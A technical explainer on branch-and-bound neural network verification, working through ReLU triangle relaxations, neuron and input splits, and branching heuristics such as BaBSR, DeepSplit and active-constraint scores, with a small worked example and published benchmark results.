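# Choosing and Pruning Case Splits in Neural Network Verification

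## How a branch-and-bound verifier works

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only a finite sample. A typical claim is that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first attempt a proof on a simplified version of the network. If the simplification is too coarse, they split the problem into two cases and attempt each one separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so much of the research is about choosing which case to split next and discarding cases without examining them.

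### The query

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) defines the condition as a description of unwanted behaviour. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if some input in the region makes the output meet the condition, and UNSAT if no input does. An UNSAT answer is therefore a proof of safety. The field's annual competition uses the same convention. Each specification defines a counterexample, so a tool proves a property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input that the tool supplies. When tools disagreed, the competition's organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reported a violation.

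A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(x1 + x2)
q = ReLU(x1 − x2)
r = ReLU(x2)

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is y = p + q + 0.1r, and the query is whether y can reach 2.5. It cannot, because on this square p + q is at most 2 and r is at most 1. Both reach their maximum at x1 = x2 = 1, so the maximum of y is 2.1. A verifier has to establish UNSAT without knowing that number beforehand.

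Many tools first rewrite the query in a standard form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) appends layers to the network so that it has a single output f, which must stay positive, and then studies the minimum of f. Extra layers can also encode "and" and "or", so the same procedure handles compound conditions. In the example, f = 2.5 − y, so an upper bound u on y gives a lower bound of 2.5 − u on f.

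### Phases and the triangle relaxation

A ReLU neuron has two linear pieces, called phases. Its output equals its input z in the active phase and is zero in the inactive phase. Suppose the verifier knows bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive everywhere. If l < 0 < u, both phases remain possible and the neuron is unstable. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range over [−2, 2] and x2 ranges over [−1, 1], so all three neurons start out unstable.

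Unstable neurons are what makes the problem hard. The graph of a ReLU across zero is a bent line, and no set of simultaneous linear constraints describes a bent line exactly. Verifiers replace it with a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and possibly some impossible ones. The standard choice for a single neuron with output h is the triangle that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe with three inequalities:

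h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two bound the output from below along the bent line. The third is the straight chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The chord lies furthest above the true output at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1 for p and q and 0.5 for r. Tighter bounds on z give a smaller triangle, which is why verifiers put so much effort into tightening the bounds of hidden neurons.

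For the example the upper edges are p ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, q ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 and r ≤ x2/2 + 1/2. Adding them with the output weights gives

y ≤ x1 + 0.05·x2 + 2.05,

and the right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it equals 3.1. Because the relaxation contains all true behaviours, a maximum below 2.5 would have proved UNSAT immediately. A maximum of 3.1 proves nothing. At the point in question the relaxation allows q = 1, while the real network computes q = 0 there, and the whole excess of 3.1 over 2.1 comes from that one neuron.

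### Bound, refute or split

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, initially containing only the original query. It takes one from the list and, in the bounding step, uses the relaxation to compute sound limits on the neurons and the output. If the upper limit on y is below 2.5, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. Otherwise the verifier tries some concrete inputs. Bunel and colleagues either sample points at random or run the real network at the point where the relaxation reached its optimum. If one of these inputs meets the condition, the search ends with SAT. In the example, the optimum is at (1, 1), where the real output is 2.1, below the required 2.5. (If the query were whether y can reach 2.0, the search would end here.) If neither the limits nor the concrete inputs resolve the subproblem, the verifier splits it in two and returns both halves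 to the list. The search ends with UNSAT when the list is empty.

The usual split fixes the phase of one unstable neuron. Splitting on p gives one subproblem with the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and p = 0, and another with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and p = x1 + x2. Together they cover the whole input region. p is linear in each half, so an exact linear equation replaces its triangle relaxation. The subproblems form a binary tree with the original query at the root. The table shows the complete tree for the example when the verifier splits p first, then q in the half where p is active, and recomputes the bounds of the remaining neurons after each split.

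| Node | Phases fixed so far | Upper limit on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x1 + 0.05·x2 + 2.05 | 3.1 | split on p |
| 2 | p inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.45·x2 + 1.05 | 2.0 | refuted |
| 3 | p active | 1.5·x1 + 0.55·x2 + 1.05 | 3.1 | split on q |
| 4 | p active, q inactive | x1 + 1.1·x2 | 2.1 | refuted |
| 5 | p active, q active | 2·x1 + 0.05·x2 + 0.05 | 2.1 | refuted |

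Node 2 reaches its largest value at (1, −1), and the others reach theirs at (1, 1). The first split tightens the limit only in node 2. Node 3 has the same limit as the root because the slack at (1, 1) came from q, and splitting on p doesn't change q's triangle, since x1 − x2 still ranges over [−2, 2] on both sides of the line x1 + x2 = 0. The split on q then removes the slack. In node 4, the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ x2 imply x2 ≥ 0, so r must be active and needs no split. In node 5, r remains unstable, but it contributes at most 0.1 to the output, so its triangle doesn't prevent the proof. The proof takes five nodes, whereas a verifier that split all three neurons on every path would build fifteen.

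### Why the search ends

Once every neuron in a subproblem has a fixed phase, each layer is linear, so the whole network is too, and the phase constraints are linear inequalities on the input. Maximising the output is then a linear program, which can be solved exactly and efficiently, leaving no relaxation error at such a leaf. Either the phases contradict each other and the leaf is empty, or the maximum lies below the threshold, or the maximising input is a real counterexample. A verifier that keeps splitting therefore reaches an answer after finitely many steps, and Wang and colleagues base the completeness of branch and bound on this fact. The guarantee requires a bounding step that accounts for the split constraints, which the earliest fast bound-propagation methods did not do.

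With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N combinations of phases, or activation patterns. The example has eight, two of which occur only at the single point (0, 0). The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have been a standard test case since 2017, have six layers of 50 ReLUs each. If all 300 ReLUs were unstable, there would be up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give the general worst case: if each of U unstable neurons has K linear pieces, an exact verifier that distinguishes the pieces may face on the order of K^U subproblems. If better bounds fix the phases of ten ReLUs before the search begins, the worst case shrinks by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. No known method avoids exponential growth in general, since the problem is NP-complete, but a tree usually closes long before every neuron's phase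 is fixed, as the example's did without fixing the phase of r.

### Neuron splits and input splits

A verifier can also use an input split, which halves the range of one input without constraining any neuron. In the example, a verifier that always halves the range of x1 obtains a limit of 1.43 for x1 in [−1, 0], which it discards, and 2.77 for x1 in [0, 1]. Splitting [0, 1] gives 1.9 for [0, 0.5] and exactly 2.5 for [0.5, 1], which does not rule out an output of 2.5. Splitting [0.5, 1] gives 2.04 and 2.32 and finishes the proof with seven nodes. The proof succeeds even though p and q stay unstable throughout the search, because smaller boxes give narrower neuron bounds and therefore thinner triangles.

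This changes the argument for termination. However often the verifier cuts, some box will straddle the line x1 = x2 and leave q unstable, so the tree never reaches a level where the network is linear on every box. But the relaxation error shrinks towards zero as the boxes get smaller, so the verifier can eventually settle any query whose threshold differs from the true maximum. If the threshold is just above the maximum, this can take very many cuts.

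Bunel and colleagues list practical advantages of splitting on inputs. Each subproblem is still a box, so it can never be empty, whereas fixing neuron phases can produce a contradiction that the verifier must detect. Narrowing an input's range also tightens the bounds of every layer, while a neuron split may not tighten the bounds of earlier layers. Input splits are less effective when the network has many inputs. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784, each with a small effect on the output, so halving one input's range barely changes the bound.

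Bunel and colleagues' 2020 experiments mostly fit this account. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, where the network has five inputs, two of their verifiers, which differed mainly in the kind of split they used, did about equally well. On convolutional networks for handwritten digits, even their best input-splitting method fell far behind a general-purpose integer-programming solver. But input splitting also came last on small synthetic networks with 5 to 25 inputs, built so that the neurons within a layer were highly correlated. In such a network, splitting one neuron constrains many neurons at once, and having few inputs does not make up for losing that advantage.

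Tool builders have since settled on rules of thumb. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report, PyRAT, which placed third, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA, which placed fourth, splits both inputs and neurons simultaneously. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the parallel mode of the verifier Marabou partitions the inputs by default only when there are ten or fewer.

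### Two families of tool

Marabou belongs to the older of two families. It runs on CPUs and descends from solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine a search over discrete choices, here the ReLU phases, with a specialised arithmetic procedure. At each node, Marabou relaxes the network, adds up how far the current assignment violates the ReLU constraints, and tries to reduce that total to zero. An assignment that reaches zero is a counterexample. Marabou stores each case split as a change to variable bounds, which makes the split quick to undo when the search backtracks. Its proof mode can record the search tree with a certificate of unsatisfiability at every leaf, so a separate checker can confirm an UNSAT answer.

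The other family, led by α,β-CROWN, relies on bound propagation. The tool replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, the chord above and a line below whose slope α it may choose between 0 and 1. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain, which avoids solving a linear program. The derivation of y ≤ x1 + 0.05·x2 + 2.05 above used this method, and one can read the bound's maximum over a box directly from the coefficients. The computation consists of matrix products, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch of subproblems at once. Kaidi Xu and colleagues used bound propagation inside branch and bound in *Fast and Complete* (2020) and reported speedups of up to five times over the verifiers of that year. A year later, Wang and colleagues added the split constraints to the propagation and reported gains of up to three orders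 of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs, on a common set of image-classification queries.

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 competition. Marabou had come second in 2023, with the highest score of any tool that used only CPUs, and was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. The ranking should not suggest that the two approaches exclude each other. Marabou runs a CROWN-style propagation by default whenever it reaches a new node, and NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, joins the clause learning of SAT solvers to bounding on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues had already shown that the SMT-based verifiers of their day were special cases of branch and bound. More recently Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, could add one and the same splitting procedure to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, although the details differ between the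 tools.

### The number of subproblems and the cost of each

The running time of any of these tools is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time spent on each. Better bounds and more careful choices of split reduce the number of subproblems but increase the average time, so whether they make the tool faster overall depends on the network.

An early example comes from Bunel and colleagues, who compared verifiers on a single processor core. Two of these, Planet and reluBaB, used the same triangle relaxation and the same kind of split, but reluBaB recomputed the bounds of all hidden neurons after every split. This raised the average time per node on 20 ACAS Xu queries more than a thousandfold, from 0.0015 to 1.69 seconds, but reluBaB still solved considerably more of the ACAS Xu queries than Planet did. On the digit networks, where each linear program takes much longer,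 reluBaB settled no queries within 100 seconds.

GPUs have cut the cost of a subproblem by several orders of magnitude since then, and the exchange still goes both ways. Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of using linear constraints to tighten bounds inside α,β-CROWN. The cheap version shrinks the input box, and the expensive version also improves the bounds of individual neurons. Both versions verified the same number of queries on each of three competition benchmarks:

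| Benchmark | Subproblems, cheap version | Subproblems, expensive version | Time, cheap version | Time, expensive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (collision avoidance) | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

On the controllers, the compute-heavy version removed 94% of the subproblems, but each remaining one took about fifteen times as long, so the total time fell by only 15%. On nn4sys, the number of subproblems fell by a fifth while the time for each roughly tripled, so verification took more than twice as long.

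## Scores for choosing which neuron to split

In the worked example, the verifier proved UNSAT with five nodes by splitting p and then q. If it had split r first, it would have needed at least seven. A real network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and at every open node the verifier must pick one without information about how the rest of the search will go. The rule it uses to pick is called a branching heuristic. Most of these rules score each unstable neuron using numbers the bounding step has already computed: the neuron's bounds l and u, the coefficients of the linear limit on the output, and sometimes the point where that limit is largest. The score therefore takes little extra computation, but it only estimates what a split would achieve, and every rule leaves out some of the split's effects.

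### Repairs and gradients

Reluplex, Marabou's 2017 predecessor, splits a neuron only after other ways of handling it have failed. It keeps a value for every variable and first uses the simplex algorithm to satisfy the linear constraints. It then looks for ReLUs whose output value isn't the correct one for their input value, and repairs one of them by changing either value. The repair may break a linear constraint, so the simplex algorithm runs again. This cycle can go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs of each ReLU and splits it when the count reaches a threshold. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original threshold was 20 and that splitting earlier is sometimes better.

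In the worked example, Reluplex might arrive at x1 = x2 = 1, p = 2, q = 0.4 and r = 1. These values satisfy all the linear constraints and give y = 2.5, but q should be 0. Setting q to 0 lowers y to 2.1, which breaks the output condition, so the simplex algorithm has to raise some variable again. After enough rounds, one of the neurons, quite possibly q, reaches the threshold. The count identifies neurons that prevent a consistent assignment, but it doesn't indicate whether splitting them would tighten any bound, and it depends on the path the simplex algorithm took. The advantage is that Reluplex never splits a neuron that hasn't needed correcting.

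Neurify, a verifier from 2018, ranks unstable neurons by gradient, or how strongly the output responds to each one. In the example, the output weights are 1, 1 and 0.1, so p and q come before r. The gradient doesn't measure the error in a neuron's relaxation. A neuron with bounds [−0.01, 5] may have a large gradient, but its chord lies at most 0.01 above the true output, so splitting it gains almost nothing.

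### BaBSR

Bunel and colleagues combined influence and relaxation error in a formula they called BaBSR. It estimates how much a split would improve the bound on the output, and it can be derived by following a single neuron through the bound computation.

Let the neuron's input be z = w·x + b, where b is its bias and x stands for the outputs of the layer before. Let c be the coefficient of the neuron's output h in the upper limit on y, once the verifier has substituted backwards from the output to this layer. If c is positive, the verifier replaces h with the chord s·z + t, where

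s = u/(u − l) and t = −ul/(u − l).

The neuron then contributes three terms to the limit:

c·s·(w·x) + c·s·b + c·t

The first term passes back to earlier layers. The second comes from the bias, and the third from the intercept of the chord, which is the relaxation error at z = 0. A split changes all three. In the inactive half h is zero and everything disappears, so the two constant terms fall by c·s·b + c·t. In the active half h equals z, the intercept disappears and the bias counts in full, so the constant terms fall by c·s·b + c·t − c·b. BaBSR takes the smaller of these two improvements:

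score = | min(c·s·b, c·(s − 1)·b) + max(c, 0)·t |

The formula uses max(c, 0) because a neuron with a negative coefficient has no intercept to remove. Increasing such a neuron's output lowers y, so the bound uses a lower line, which in this method has slope s and passes through the origin.

Only the intercept terms remain in the worked example because all biases are zero. They are 1 for p, 1 for q and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for r, so BaBSR splits p or q. If p were instead ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.5), its bounds would be [−1.5, 2.5], with s = 0.625 and t = 0.9375. Its bias term would be −0.1875, since the active half would count the bias in full, and its score would drop to 0.75.

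The formula leaves out the first term, c·s·(w·x), and its effects in earlier layers. Computing that part exactly would take up to two backward passes for every candidate, whereas without it a single backward pass scores all neurons. Bunel and colleagues observed that the two constants usually dominate when the weights and biases within each layer have similar magnitudes. In the small example, however, the omission makes the score too high. Splitting p removes the intercept of 1 in the active half but raises the slope of p's contribution from 0.5 to 1. At x1 = x2 = 1, where x1 + x2 = 2, the steeper slope adds exactly 1 back, so the limit stays at 3.1 even though the estimated improvement was 1.

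BaBSR also assumes that all other neurons keep their bounds. The table shows what each possible first split does in the example when the verifier recomputes the bounds.

| First split | Limit on y, inactive half | Limit on y, active half | Nodes in the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| q | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| r | 2.67 | 2.77 | 7 |

Since the input of r is x2 itself, splitting r halves the range of x2 and narrows the bounds of both p and q. The larger of the two limits drops from 3.1 to 2.77, more than for either of the other splits, although r's score is only 0.05. BaBSR's choice is still the right one here, because a split on p or q closes one half immediately, while a split on r leaves both halves open. So even a perfect prediction of the next bound would not fully predict the size of the tree.

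### How BaBSR performed

Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR in 2020 on two convolutional networks for handwritten digits, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced version with 1,226. They checked whether the predicted digit could change if every pixel shifted by up to a given amount. They used 1,000 queries on the larger network and 1,200 on the smaller, with an hour for each query. To select competitors, they first ran all the tools on queries that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet (which has no rule for prioritising neurons) and Neurify timed out on every one. These timeouts are weak evidence about the scores alone, because the tools also differed in their bounds, linear-programming solvers and methods for finding counterexamples.

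The comparison with the mixed-integer solver is better evidence of where the score fails, since both methods used the same bounds on hidden neurons. On the larger network, BaBSR was clearly ahead at every level of difficulty. On the reduced network, its lead shrank as the queries got harder, and the solver was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspected that the score's estimates stop being informative after many splits. Solving a linear program took 0.17 seconds on the reduced network and more than 5 seconds on the larger one, so the search on the larger network ended before making that many splits.

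The score did worst on the synthetic networks with highly correlated neurons, because the formula ignores how a split affects other neurons in the same layer. A variant that recomputed the bounds of one layer with linear programs did better, as the tighter bounds also made the later scores more accurate. Splits in large, sparsely connected convolutional layers often achieved little, so BaBSR considers those layers last. When all the scores are close to zero, the paper recommends another method, such as picking at random with a preference for denser layers.

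BaBSR is still used despite these weaknesses. FSB, a lookahead method from 2021, uses BaBSR to shortlist candidates and then computes their bounds. Work from 2026 still uses BaBSR as the baseline.

### Effects on later layers

In a network with several hidden layers, a split also tightens the bounds of neurons further on, whose triangles then become thinner. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, call this the indirect effect and add it to the score. Their bounding method keeps, for every neuron, a linear equation and a list of errors, one from each earlier unstable neuron. The direct score of neuron n is the amount by which the output bound improves when its own error disappears. The full score is

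score(n) = direct(n) + Σ a(n, m) · score(m),

where the sum runs over the neurons m in later hidden layers. The factor a(n, m) estimates what fraction of m's relaxation error would vanish if the verifier split n. Suppose m has bounds [−1, 4] and a score of 2, and n contributes an error of +1 to m's input. Splitting n would lower m's upper bound from 4 to 3, a quarter of the way to zero, where m would become stable. So a(n, m) is 1/4, and m adds 0.5 to the score of n. For a negative error the method divides by the lower bound instead. The last hidden layer has only direct scores, so the computation starts there and works backwards.

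In 2021, Henriksen and Lomuscio measured how much the indirect effect contributes on only one network, a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons. With the full score, their tool solved 75 queries in 31.6 seconds and explored 8,643 branches on average. With the direct score alone, it solved the same number in 429.9 seconds with 174,040 branches, about twenty times as many. The bounds mattered even more than the score. When they switched off the tighter of the tool's two bounding methods, the average rose to 1.47 million branches and the tool solved three fewer queries.

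The worked example has only one hidden layer, so the indirect part is zero and the scores are again 1, 1 and 0.05. Like BaBSR, DeepSplit misses the effect of r on p and q because all three are in the same layer. It also ignores the change in slope that cancelled the gain from splitting p. The DeepSplit paper found that this effect made no significant difference in ReLU networks.

### Balanced halves

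The scores so far are meant to pick splits that improve the bound. Polarity, which Wu and colleagues introduced in their 2020 work on running Marabou in parallel, is meant to pick splits that produce two subproblems of similar difficulty. They illustrate this with one split whose subproblems take 10 and 300 seconds and another whose subproblems take 150 and 160. Balance alone wouldn't help a single processor, which would take 310 seconds with either split, but two processors working in parallel would finish after 300 seconds with the first split and 160 with the second.

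For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the polarity is

P = (u + l)/(u − l),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the bounds are symmetric. If P is close to 1, the inactive half covers only a short piece of the neuron's input range and is probably easy, while the active half is almost as hard as the original problem. The verifier therefore prefers neurons with P close to zero. Wu and colleagues also observed that neurons in early layers are more likely to tighten other bounds, since more neurons depend on them. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) combines the two ideas for networks that output only signs: among the first k candidates, counted from the input, Marabou splits the one whose polarity is closest to zero.

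Polarity is closely related to BaBSR's intercept, which one can rewrite as

t = (u − l)(1 − P²)/4.

The intercept is large when the neuron's range is both wide and symmetric. Polarity measures only the symmetry, not the width or the neuron's influence on the output. In the example, all three neurons have P = 0, so polarity can't distinguish r, which has a weight of 0.1, from the other two. Symmetric bounds also don't guarantee balanced subproblems. Splitting p gives one subproblem that the verifier refutes at once and another whose limit on y is no better than the root's.

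### Errors at the relaxed solution

When the verifier fails to refute a subproblem, it has at least one point where the relaxed network meets the unwanted condition. If the real network doesn't meet the condition at that point, the point is a spurious counterexample, and the verifier can check which neurons have impossible values there.

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, introduced the sum of errors that Marabou tries to reduce to zero. For a neuron with input z and relaxed output h, the error is

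E = min(h − z, h).

The first argument is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Because the relaxation keeps h at or above both z and zero, E is the distance between h and the true output. At the relaxed optimum of the example's root, the errors are 0 for p, 1 for q and 0 for r.

A linear-programming solver cannot minimise the sum directly because the formula contains a minimum. The method therefore picks a phase for every neuron, which makes the sum linear, and minimises it. It then switches the phase of one neuron, minimises the new sum, and accepts or rejects the switch at random, with a bias towards lower sums. A neuron's pseudo-impact is a moving average of how much the minimised sum changes each time the method tries switching that neuron's phase. Marabou splits the neuron with the highest pseudo-impact.

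In the example, if the guess is that p and r are active and q is inactive, the smallest possible sum of errors with y ≥ 2.5 is 0.4. Changing the guess for p raises it to 2.4, changing r raises it to 1.4, and changing q leaves it at 0.4. After one attempt each, the order is p, r, q, with r above q even though q causes all the slack at the root and splitting r first leads to a larger tree. The measure captures how much a neuron's phase matters for a consistent assignment, which is useful when searching for a counterexample, but not how much splitting the neuron improves the bound. A neuron's average is also based on little or no data until the search has changed its phase a few times.

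A 2026 method uses the errors more directly. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, multiply the size of each neuron's coefficient by its relaxation gap at the spurious counterexample:

score = |c| · (chord at z* − ReLU(z*)),

where z* is the neuron's input at that point. The method needs no linear program to find the point, since the signs of the coefficients in the output limit already identify the corner of the box where that limit is largest.

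The score is zero for neurons whose lower line enters the bound, because α,β-CROWN can already adjust the slope of that line. The chord is fixed by l and u, so only a split or tighter bounds can improve it. This score is called the directional relaxation gap. It is in effect BaBSR's intercept term, with the gap measured at the relevant point instead of at z = 0. BaBSR cannot distinguish p from q in the example, but the directional gap is 0 for p, 1 for q and 0 for r, so this method splits q.

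The gain from that is small. The split on q removes the error at (1, 1), but the optimum in the active half moves to (1, −1), where p has a gap of 1 and the limit is still 3.0. The tree has five nodes either way.

Li and colleagues motivate their score with an example of two neurons of equal weight. The first has bounds [−2, 18] and the second has bounds [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, the second neuron has the larger gap, 2.0 against 1.0, so a rule that picks the neuron with the widest bounds would choose the wrong one. BaBSR would choose the right one, at least with zero biases, because its intercept terms are 1.8 for the first neuron and 2.0 for the second. The argument for using the new score instead of BaBSR therefore depends on the experiments.

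They built the score into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR on three classifiers for small colour images (CIFAR-10) and one for digits (MNIST), using a single GPU. They also ran FSB as a reference for how well a method can do by trying out splits. The table gives the mean number of branches, with medians in brackets, and the mean time.

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, directional gap | Branches, FSB | Time, BaBSR | Time, directional gap | Time, FSB |
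|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) | 8.5 s | 9.6 s | 8.4 s |

The directional gap was faster than BaBSR on average on two of the four networks and slower on the other two. On the Wide network it was at least as fast on 93% of the queries, but a few hard ones produced such large trees that its average time was longer. The medians show that most queries on three of the networks needed five branches or fewer, so a handful of queries determines each average. FSB had the lowest average time on every network except Deep.

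The ablations are more informative about the design. When the authors replaced the relaxation's coefficients with gradients of the real network at the same point, the average on the Deep network rose from 8 branches to 310,939. A real gradient vanishes wherever a ReLU is inactive, so the score misses neurons that still loosen the bound. Measuring the gap at the centre of the input region instead of at the spurious counterexample made little difference on the Deep network (11 branches) but required about 50% more branches on the Wide one. Also counting the gaps of the lower lines raised the average on the Base network from 578 to 43,855 branches, over the queries that both versions solved. The direction of that last result is plausible, but the rows in the head-to-head comparison add up to 124 wins and one loss for the one-sided score, while the reported total is 63 wins and no losses.

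The method has two further weaknesses. The corner of the box may violate the subproblem's phase constraints, so deep in the tree the score may measure errors at a point outside the subproblem's region. Also, if the remaining slack comes entirely from lower lines, every neuron scores zero.

### Active constraints and the cost of a split

A score has to suit the verifier's relaxation. BaBSR estimates how a split affects triangle-style bounds of individual neurons. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) also uses constraints that jointly restrict several neurons in a layer, which BaBSR's estimate leaves out. The paper's verifier, MN-BaB, adds each constraint to the bound with a non-negative weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and tunes the weights to make the bound as tight as possible. If a constraint's weight is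 positive after tuning, the constraint is active, and loosening it would loosen the bound.

The active-constraint score of neuron j is

|γᵀP|ⱼ + |γᵀP̂|ⱼ,

where γ holds the multipliers and P and P̂ hold the constraints' coefficients for the outputs and inputs of the layer's ReLUs. A neuron scores highly if it has large coefficients in constraints with large multipliers. Splitting it makes its own encoding exact and so tightens all of those constraints together. The bounding step has already computed every number in the formula.

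Ferrari and colleagues also introduced a cost-adjusted rule, which divides each neuron's score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations in the next bounding step. A split in an early layer forces the verifier to recompute the bounds of all later layers, while a split near the output requires much less work. If an early neuron scores 1.0 and a late one 0.8, but the early split requires twice as many operations, the rule picks the late one. The rule doesn't account for the work of solving any extra subproblems that a split leads to later.

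They tested the combinations in 2022 on the first 100 test images for two networks with the same architecture, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger regularisation, which makes a network easier to verify. All versions in the table use the multi-neuron constraints.

| Rule | Verified, ResNet6-A | Mean time, ResNet6-A | Verified, ResNet6-B | Mean time, ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
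| BaBSR | 47 | 212.8 s | 63 | 65.5 s |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | 48 | 202.7 s | 65 | 51.1 s |
| FSB | 45 | 239.7 s | 64 | 67.0 s |
| Active constraints | 51 | 186.4 s | 65 | 52.0 s |
| Active constraints, cost-adjusted | 55 | 170.7 s | 67 | 37.8 s |

The rules differ by a few images out of a hundred, and timeouts pull the mean times closer together. The number of subproblems shows a clearer difference between the rules. Active constraints needed fewer subproblems than BaBSR on 75% of the ResNet6-A properties and on all of the ResNet6-B properties, often by a factor of ten or more.

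BaBSR did better than the active-constraint score on most of the older, smaller benchmark networks in the same paper. On the digit network ConvBig, with both rules cost-adjusted, BaBSR verified 78.3% of 1,000 images in 20.8 seconds on average, while the active-constraint score verified 77.2% in 46.2 seconds. Ferrari and colleagues attribute the active-constraint score's advantage on larger networks to more complex interactions between neurons, which make more of the joint constraints active and the score more informative. When few constraints are active, most neurons score at or near zero. A verifier without joint constraints cannot use this score, but cost adjustment works with any score.

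### Activations other than ReLU

The obvious place to split a ReLU's input range is zero, because the function is linear on each side. A smooth activation such as the sigmoid remains curved on both sides of any split, so the verifier must choose where to split as well as which neuron to split, and each half needs a new relaxation. The midpoint can be a poor choice. For a sigmoid with input range [−2, 10], the midpoint is 4, where the function has already reached 0.98, so the left half contains nearly all of the curvature.

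GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues presented in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025), chooses the neuron and the cutting point separately. It optimises cutting points in advance for many possible input ranges and stores them in a table, so looking one up during the search takes very little computation. To choose the neuron, it estimates the bound after each candidate split from linear bounds it has already computed, which avoids propagating back through all the earlier layers. Unlike BaBSR's estimate, this one includes the change in the neuron's slope, the effect that cancelled the gain from splitting p. But the stored bounds were computed before the split, so the estimate still leaves out any tightening of other neurons. The stored cutting points have a similar limitation, because a point that gives a tight relaxation of one neuron in isolation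 may not be the best one for verifying the property.

### Scores for input dimensions

A verifier that splits inputs has fewer candidates, so it can compare them more carefully. The simplest rule halves the input with the widest range. It needs no computation, but it ignores the network and cannot choose between x1 and x2 in the example. ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, which it estimates from gradients.

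Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB instead tries halving each input's range in turn, computes a fast bound for both halves, and picks the input whose worse half has the best bound. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu queries, this produced about a tenth as many nodes as the widest-range rule, with no increase in the average time per node. Over all 188 queries, BaBSB settled 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. However, BaBSB has to compute two bounds per input before every split, which means 1,568 bounds for an image with 784 pixels.

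Looking only at the worse half can also hide a useful difference. In the example, halving x1 gives bounds of 1.43 and 2.77, and halving x2 gives 2.67 and 2.77. The two splits tie under BaBSB's rule, but the split on x1 lets the verifier discard half the square immediately. Bunel and colleagues mention using the better half or the product of the two bounds as alternatives.

DeepSplit's formula also scores inputs, so the verifier can compare them with neurons on one scale. An input has no relaxation error of its own, so its score comes entirely from its effect on neurons. For each neuron, the method estimates the fraction by which halving the input would narrow the neuron's range, multiplies this by the neuron's score, and adds up the results. Halving x1 narrows the ranges of p and q by a quarter each, so x1 scores 0.5. If one uses the absolute values of the coefficients, x2 scores 0.525 because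 it also slightly affects r. Both scores are below the score of 1 for p and q, so DeepSplit would split a neuron. Splitting neurons does lead to the smaller tree, with five nodes against seven when the verifier keeps halving x1. Between the two inputs, DeepSplit ranks x2 slightly higher, although it is the worse choice. The tool considers inputs only down to a set depth of the tree, to guarantee that the search ends.

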